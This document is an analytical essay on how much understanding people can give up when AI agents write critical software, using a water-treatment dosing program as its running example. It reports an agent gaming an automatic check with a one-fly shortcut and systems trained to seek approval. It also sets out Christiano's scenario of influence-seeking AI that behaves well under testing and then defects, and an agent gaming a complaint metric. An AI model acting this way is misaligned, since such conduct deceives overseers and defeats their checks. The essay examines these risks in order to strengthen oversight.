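- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

This requires more than approval, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since teaching students about it in Skitka's experiments did not reduce the number of problems they missed.

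Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as lifts, that are subject to certain EU safety laws.

Even then, the Act may not cover the dosing program. It regulates AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. A program that follows fixed rules may not meet this definition, even if an AI agent wrote every line. Much of the ordinary software that agents now write could fall outside the Act for the same reason.

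### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Green compared the oversight these policies call for with research on how people use such systems, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide that oversight.

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad systems seem acceptable. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. If that person cannot recognise the algorithm's mistakes, the public gets little protection, and the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

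Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their planned form of oversight works. The public could review both before an agency adopted the system. The water utility might gather such evidence by giving operators a simulated day with a frozen temperature sensor and counting how many notice.

There is also a good case for oversight rules. Without them, an employer could deploy a system that nobody can stop, or forbid staff to overrule it. The AI Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which gives them some support when they ask for time or say no. Imperfect reviewers still catch some errors, as they did in the experiment with silent defects. People harmed by a decision also need someone who can reconsider it.

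Green's criticism is therefore strongest when an organisation justifies deploying a system that would otherwise be too dangerous by saying a person will oversee it. It is weaker when the system is already safe enough and the overseer only has to make it safer. An oversight rule can do that well even if reviewers miss most errors.

### What overseers need in practice

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes what oversight involves in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks acceptably.

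In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the automatic check accepted. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked. With another group of flies, the same method could easily have given a wrong answer.

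Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming languages Python and MATLAB start counting from zero and one, respectively, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs, and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher therefore looked for signs that were easy to check, such as whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should when a fly walks. This check would catch some serious errors, but not a shift of one frame.

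Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, to name two cities.

Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and intervene in time. They found that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and visibility that people need to decide when to use them. Their main evidence helps explain how a person can be formally in charge and still miss an error, but it comes from close observation of one laboratory, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

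One recommendation is for organisations to decide in advance who may stop an AI agent, demand its records or reject its output, and to give those people time for the work. A water utility, for example, could name an operator on every shift who may switch to manual dosing without asking a manager, and never penalise that operator for a false alarm.

The utility could also limit the agent's output to what its engineers can review. If one engineer has ten hours a week for review and needs two hours to understand a typical change, the agent should make no more than five changes a week to the code that controls the pumps. It could still change the display screens more freely. If the utility wanted 40 changes a week to the pump code, it would need eight engineers, or it would have to accept that nobody understood most of the changes.

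## Deciding how much understanding to give up

People hold most of their beliefs without having seen the evidence for them, so a utility that uses changes nobody understands may be less reckless than it looks. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that such beliefs are often rational, and gives the example of believing that smoking causes lung cancer.

### The case for relying on experts

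Suppose a doctor has good evidence that a drug works and a patient has none. If the patient has good reasons to think the doctor has studied the question properly, the patient has a good reason to believe the drug works. This reason is based on evidence about the doctor rather than the drug, but Hardwig thinks it can still be better than anything patients could work out for themselves, since people who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Patients can raise objections, but they usually have to let the doctor judge their merit.

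Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and another 50 collecting data. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without personally having the evidence, or only the community knows it.

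The engineer who accepts a program from an agent seems to be in the same position, but Hardwig's argument has two conditions that AI may not meet. First, a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, people understood each part of the work, but for a 10,000-line program the chain may end with the agent. Second, Hardwig accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Bias matters less among equals, who can expose it by testing each other's arguments, but the agent may have no human equals who can do this. The argument therefore most strongly supports relying on AI where some people can still check the parts.

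### Choosing which source to trust

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argues that laypeople don't have to trust experts blindly. When two experts disagree, a layperson can look at their past records, interests and credentials, how they argue, and who agrees with them. All of these tests apply to AI systems, but some work much less well.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence. Most people could not predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether a prediction was right. At the water plant, the agent might predict how much chlorine will remain at the farthest taps, and the utility can measure it a few weeks later. A record of such predictions is useful even if nobody understands how the agent makes them. It is less useful for pipe corrosion, because the developer will probably have replaced the model several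 times before the pipes show any damage.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An agent's developer has a similar interest in sales, and the agent may have learned to seek approval. The utility can look for a checker whose developer gains nothing from sales of the agent. But outsiders have difficulty detecting a bias that a whole field shares, and developers who use similar training methods may produce systems with the same bias.

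Credentials show that people who know a subject have judged someone competent in it. Benchmark scores and outside evaluations do the same for AI. However, a person who passes a demanding engineering exam can usually also do related work, while a model's abilities may be much more uneven. For example, two models roughly tied on Epoch AI's index but scored 65% and 82% on Epoch's own work.

A layperson can also learn something from a debate they can't fully follow. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick and smooth answers are a weaker sign, since people can practise them. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it. Approval training rewards a convincing manner, so the engineer should give an AI system's manner almost no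 weight. Even a complete set of answers is weaker evidence from an AI system than from a person, because a model can produce a plausible reply to any objection in seconds.

Agreement is the easiest test to misuse. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Goldman shows this with probabilities. What matters is whether a second expert who knows the first one's opinion would be more likely to agree if it were true than if it were false. Suppose that 10% of dosing programs are dangerous, and that an AI checker approves 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the dangerous ones:

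| Checks that the program has passed | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One checker | 3.6% |
| Two independent checkers | 1.2% |
| One checker and a copy that always agrees with it | 3.6% |
| One checker and another with similar training | 3.0% |

In the last row, of the programs the first checker approved, the second approves 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the dangerous ones, so its approval adds very little. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes a sensible way to use such checkers. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them what is wrong with it. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi does not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

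*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople who try to decide between conflicting human experts won't reliably reach better-justified judgements. That is a fair warning about subtle disagreements. But unlike a juror listening to two expert witnesses, the engineer can collect a new track record before relying on either source.

### What people lose when a proof explains nothing

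Mathematicians have argued for 50 years about what a result is worth if nobody can follow the reasoning. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. For part of the proof, a computer checked nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, too many for people to check by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem brought an empirical element into mathematics (*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, 2026), because mathematicians who accepted it were relying partly on something like an experiment. He also imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose colleagues begin to accept theorems just because "Simon says" they are true. Accepting a theorem because of a computer's output follows the same pattern, although people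 have better evidence about how computers work than the Martians have about Simon.

The mathematician William Thurston drew a different lesson in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof came from people's desire to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He saw advancing human understanding as the purpose of mathematics. More than 20 years after the proof appeared, Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still described the result as "not yet fully understood".

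In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied Thurston's idea to AI. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers faster than anyone can do this work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example of why a proof's length is a poor guide to its value. One of Bessis's favourite theorems took only a few pages to prove once the right preliminaries were in place.

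DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go much further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, describing OpenAI's release of 722 papers as industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing its proof. They now say a machine-checked proof that nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". As a test, they challenge AI companies to pick one theorem and send someone to an American Mathematical Society meeting to explain it and answer the audience's questions.

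The paper's test is a good test of understanding, much like a comprehension audit, but some of the paper's claims about formal checking are too strong. It predicts that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, yet several checkers have accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also attributes the two kernels' failure on the Collatz disproof to shared blind spots, but the kernels had different bugs.

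In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a traditional proof gives readers a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they could check it alone. This requires the proof to be intelligible and shareable. De Toffoli and Duede admit that in practice mathematicians trust each other's work in distant fields, and that published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The difference between a traditional proof and a machine-checked one is therefore partly one of degree. Still, a mathematician who doubts a step in a readable proof can examine that step.

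### Believing a proof checker is also trust

Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis today have neither read the proof nor run the checkers. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman does believe such results, but contrasts them with a claim that people can test in their own minds, that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. Trying and failing to picture a third crossing convinces people in a way that a certificate can't.

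Friedman is right that this is epistemic dependence, but Lean passes Goldman's tests unusually well. A checker isn't rewarded for accepting a proof, its developers publish its failures, and people have written other checkers in different programming languages. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. An agent's claim that its own program is safe has none of these advantages, so the utility should treat the two kinds of authority very differently.

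*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* concludes that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would lead, because by 2026 people trusted the kernel's result and questioned the formal statement instead.

### What a certified answer is good for

A verified answer can be useful long before anyone explains it. In 1976, the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be correct only if a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis held. The November release also proved that generalisation, so Miller's test is now certain to be correct, and people can use it without knowing why the generalisation holds. DeMillo and Lipton reply that hardly anyone goes through the literature deleting the "ifs", and that a result conditional on a conjecture is still valid if the conjecture turns out to be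 false. That is true, but a conditional result is much less useful to someone who needs an answer.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that verified machine proofs add to the tools mathematicians have. Mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully understood, and the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was too long for any one person to understand completely. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In the same article, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.

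Explanations can also come later. In 1896, mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. DeMillo and Lipton mention the elementary proof that Erdős and Selberg found half a century later. But a later explanation isn't guaranteed, as the four-colour theorem shows. An audit of the Riemann release, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), examined a condition whose name suggested a geometric idea but which was true of everything. The proof was still valid, but the condition did not help explain why the hypothesis holds. The audit could not locate the ideas the proof depends on among the archive's 1.48 million components, and described the result as accepted by the kernel but "not understood".

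Someone also has to explain the proofs that machines produce. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that once machines can produce and check proofs, funding bodies may decide that they no longer need to pay people to understand them. Idrissi, who values knowing that a statement is true even without an illuminating proof, agrees that people need time and recognition for this work. András Juhász, in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep AI from working on unsolved problems.

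A wrong explanation may be worse than none. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that if mathematicians accepted a faulty written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because of a Lean proof that did not match it, they would completely misunderstand the problem.

Much of this dispute is about what mathematics is for, which evidence cannot settle. The utility's purpose is clearer. For the dose ceiling, the engineer needs only a reliable yes or no. An explanation matters when an operator has to judge an unusual dose or someone wants to change the program.

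### Would an aligned system make understanding unnecessary?

So far, people have needed understanding partly to protect themselves against AI systems that make mistakes or mislead them. Suppose instead that the agent is highly competent, shares the utility's goals and always says when it is unsure. People could then rely on it as they rely on a good doctor, and it would explain its work whenever that would help them. For any single decision, they would lose little by not understanding.

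But they would have to know that the agent was like this and had stayed so. Idrissi asks how people would know that a system was still reliable if they stopped checking, since it might behave differently after an update or on a new kind of problem. Suppose the agent makes 40 changes a week and engineers examine two at random. If an update makes 10% of the changes dangerous, and the engineers recognise every dangerous change they examine, they have a 19% chance of finding one in the first week and a 90% chance within 11 weeks. If nobody examines any changes, the utility may not find out about the danger until there is an accident.

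One reply is that people can notice bad results without understanding their cause. A chlorine monitor will detect an overdose even if nobody can read the code, and a few specialists can do the audits for everyone. This works well for dangers that people know how to measure, but less well for harms that appear slowly or that nobody has thought to measure. AI tools could look for these harms, but Schliesser (2026) points out in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that machines built to check other machines would themselves be hard to inspect. Schliesser compares this to governments that create a bureaucracy to keep track of a population and then need someone to keep track of the bureaucracy, and expects the demand for skilled human checking to grow.

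People also need understanding to change their minds about what they want. More chlorine kills more microbes, but it also creates by-products that may be harmful over many years, and some people dislike the taste. An agent could follow the town's present wishes perfectly while few residents knew there was a choice to make. Braverman (2026) argues similarly in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators, when they could ask what they want to happen.

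An aligned agent could tell the residents about the choice and describe the consequences of each option. They would need to understand the options, but not the code, so this argument is only a reason to preserve much less understanding than the engineer would need for a full review. But whoever describes the options can influence the decision, so residents need at least one source of advice independent of the agent.

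The last argument is that the utility might lose access to the agent. The agent's developer might raise its prices, go bankrupt or suffer a long outage, and a well-aligned agent cannot prevent all of these. If nobody at the plant can set doses without it, the utility has to accept whatever terms it is offered. A plant can avoid this by keeping a simple controller and operators who have practised using it. The usual reply is that people already depend on electricity and can't go back to living without it, but hospitals still keep generators.

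Alignment would therefore reduce how much people need to understand, but not eliminate it. Someone would still have to understand the aims the agent is meant to serve, the evidence that it still serves them, and how to return to manual control. An aligned agent should recommend that people keep this understanding, because the next version may not be aligned.

Apart from any risk, some philosophers think a life in which other minds do nearly all the thinking lacks something valuable, even if every answer is correct. People will disagree about how much this matters, but it seems a stronger reason for a person to study mathematics than for an engineer to read the code for a display screen.

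### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

Even if each decision to delegate is sensible, many of them together could leave people with little control. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one way this might happen:

1. Trial and error is good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade people to vote for a candidate, but it's much harder to test whether it has helped them to decide wisely.
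2. AI makes this kind of search far more powerful, so society gets better at pursuing measurable goals much faster than other goals.
3. Organisations use measures that roughly track what people want, such as profits or the number of reported crimes. Under enough pressure, the measures stop tracking it. Reported crime can fall because there is less crime or because fewer victims report it.
4. People notice some of these failures and correct the measures. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to make the corrections too, and they judge that AI by further measures.
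5. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

A water utility might reward its AI agent for reducing complaints. The agent could do this by improving the water or by making the complaint form harder to find. The number of complaints could fall either way, so a manager would need to understand the agent's work to tell which it had done.

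Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have a reason to perform well while people are testing them. They could keep behaving well until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster weakened human control. Many of them might then fail or stop cooperating at the same time, and people who depended on them everywhere could not recover.

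The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that this resembles the familiar problem of employees whose interests differ from their employer's, and that economists' models of this problem do not predict disaster when employees are much more capable than their employer. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined that research in 2020 and found that it settled little either way. Few of the models consider an employer who is much less capable than the employee or unaware of what the employee might do, and most assume that courts can enforce contracts.

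AI may also make some vague goals easier to pursue, which weakens the second step. A language model can summarize thousands of complaints, so the utility no longer has to rely on a single number. This helps only if the summaries are accurate. The experiments on approval training and false reports are evidence that systems can learn to satisfy a measure without doing the intended work, but not that a whole society would fail to correct the problem.

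### Kulveit's argument about human influence

Christiano's scenario involves systems that pursue the wrong goals. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it.

The argument begins with the fact that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create its ideas and pass them on. This gives people influence beyond their formal rights. For instance, operators can refuse to run a dangerous water plant.

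As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at these tasks, an organisation that keeps using people may lose out to one that doesn't, so each replacement may make sense for the organisation that makes it. But a strike does less harm to a company that needs few workers, and a government that raises most of its money from automated industries depends less on its citizens' cooperation.

The losses can then reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on people can lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws can make it easier to replace more people. AI-written news and entertainment may also make the changes seem natural. Formal rights such as voting might survive for a long time, but people would find them harder to use well if they no longer understood how the economy or the government worked. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could eventually become irreversible.

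Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system faithful to the people it works for. Citizens and shareholders could ask their AI advisers how to protect their interests, and the advisers would warn them early. People can also have influence without being needed as workers, as retired people do when they own property and vote.

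These replies make the outcome less likely, but how much less depends on who controls the systems. A faithful adviser may do little to help a citizen against a government whose own AI systems are just as faithful to it. Property and votes also depend on institutions continuing to respect them. Kulveit and colleagues, however, give reasons to expect a direction of change but no good way to estimate how far or how quickly it would go. Governments could also slow it, for example by reserving certain decisions for people.

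Neither argument is a good reason for one utility to reject one program, because that choice would hardly affect society's dependence on AI. They are better reasons for governments to require essential services to keep some people who can run them, since each utility could otherwise save money by relying on the others to keep such people.

### Questions that decide a particular case

How much understanding the engineer can give up depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether people could undo it, whether they have checks that do not rely on the agent, and whether they could stop using the program. The answers differ between parts of the same program:

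| Question | Code that controls the pumps | Layout of the display screens |
|---|---|---|
| What could a mistake do? | Make many people ill | Annoy operators |
| Can people undo it? | They can correct the dose, but not an illness | Yes, within minutes |
| What can check it independently? | A proof, fault tests and a separate chlorine monitor | Operators who use the screens |
| Can the utility withdraw? | Only if operators can still set doses | Yes, by restoring the old layout |

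The engineer can accept the layout without reading it. They should not let the pump program control the pumps on Friday, but they could let it recommend doses while operators make the decisions. Before then, they should add a minimum dose to the specification, ask the agent to repair the sensor defect and repeat the frozen-sensor test. An operator can reject a strange recommendation before the dose reaches the water, which makes mistakes much easier to undo.

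A month of good recommendations would not be enough to justify handing over control. After thirty days without a dangerous recommendation, the true rate could still be almost one day in ten, and results from a warm month say little about how the system would perform in winter. The engineer should use the month to finish the full review and replay a simulated year that includes floods, cold water and failed sensors.

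The utility should also install the separate chlorine monitor, which has its own sensor and runs code that people wrote and understand. After the full review, the program has about a 2% chance of containing a dangerous defect. If the monitor prevents harm in 95% of such cases, the chance of harm falls to about 0.1%, and the expected loss falls from about $110,000 to about $5,500. If training has favoured defects that reviewers overlook, the chance of harm is instead about 0.4%. The monitor reduces the risk in both cases because it measures the water, regardless of why the agent wrote the code as it did.

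Once the program controls the pumps, the engineer no longer needs to remember every line, but somebody on each shift must know how to recognize a safe dose and how to take over. The utility can test this with unannounced drills. If the stored treated water lasts two hours and operators need three to restore safe manual dosing, the utility cannot safely stop relying on the program, and it should limit the program to recommendations until operators can take over in time.
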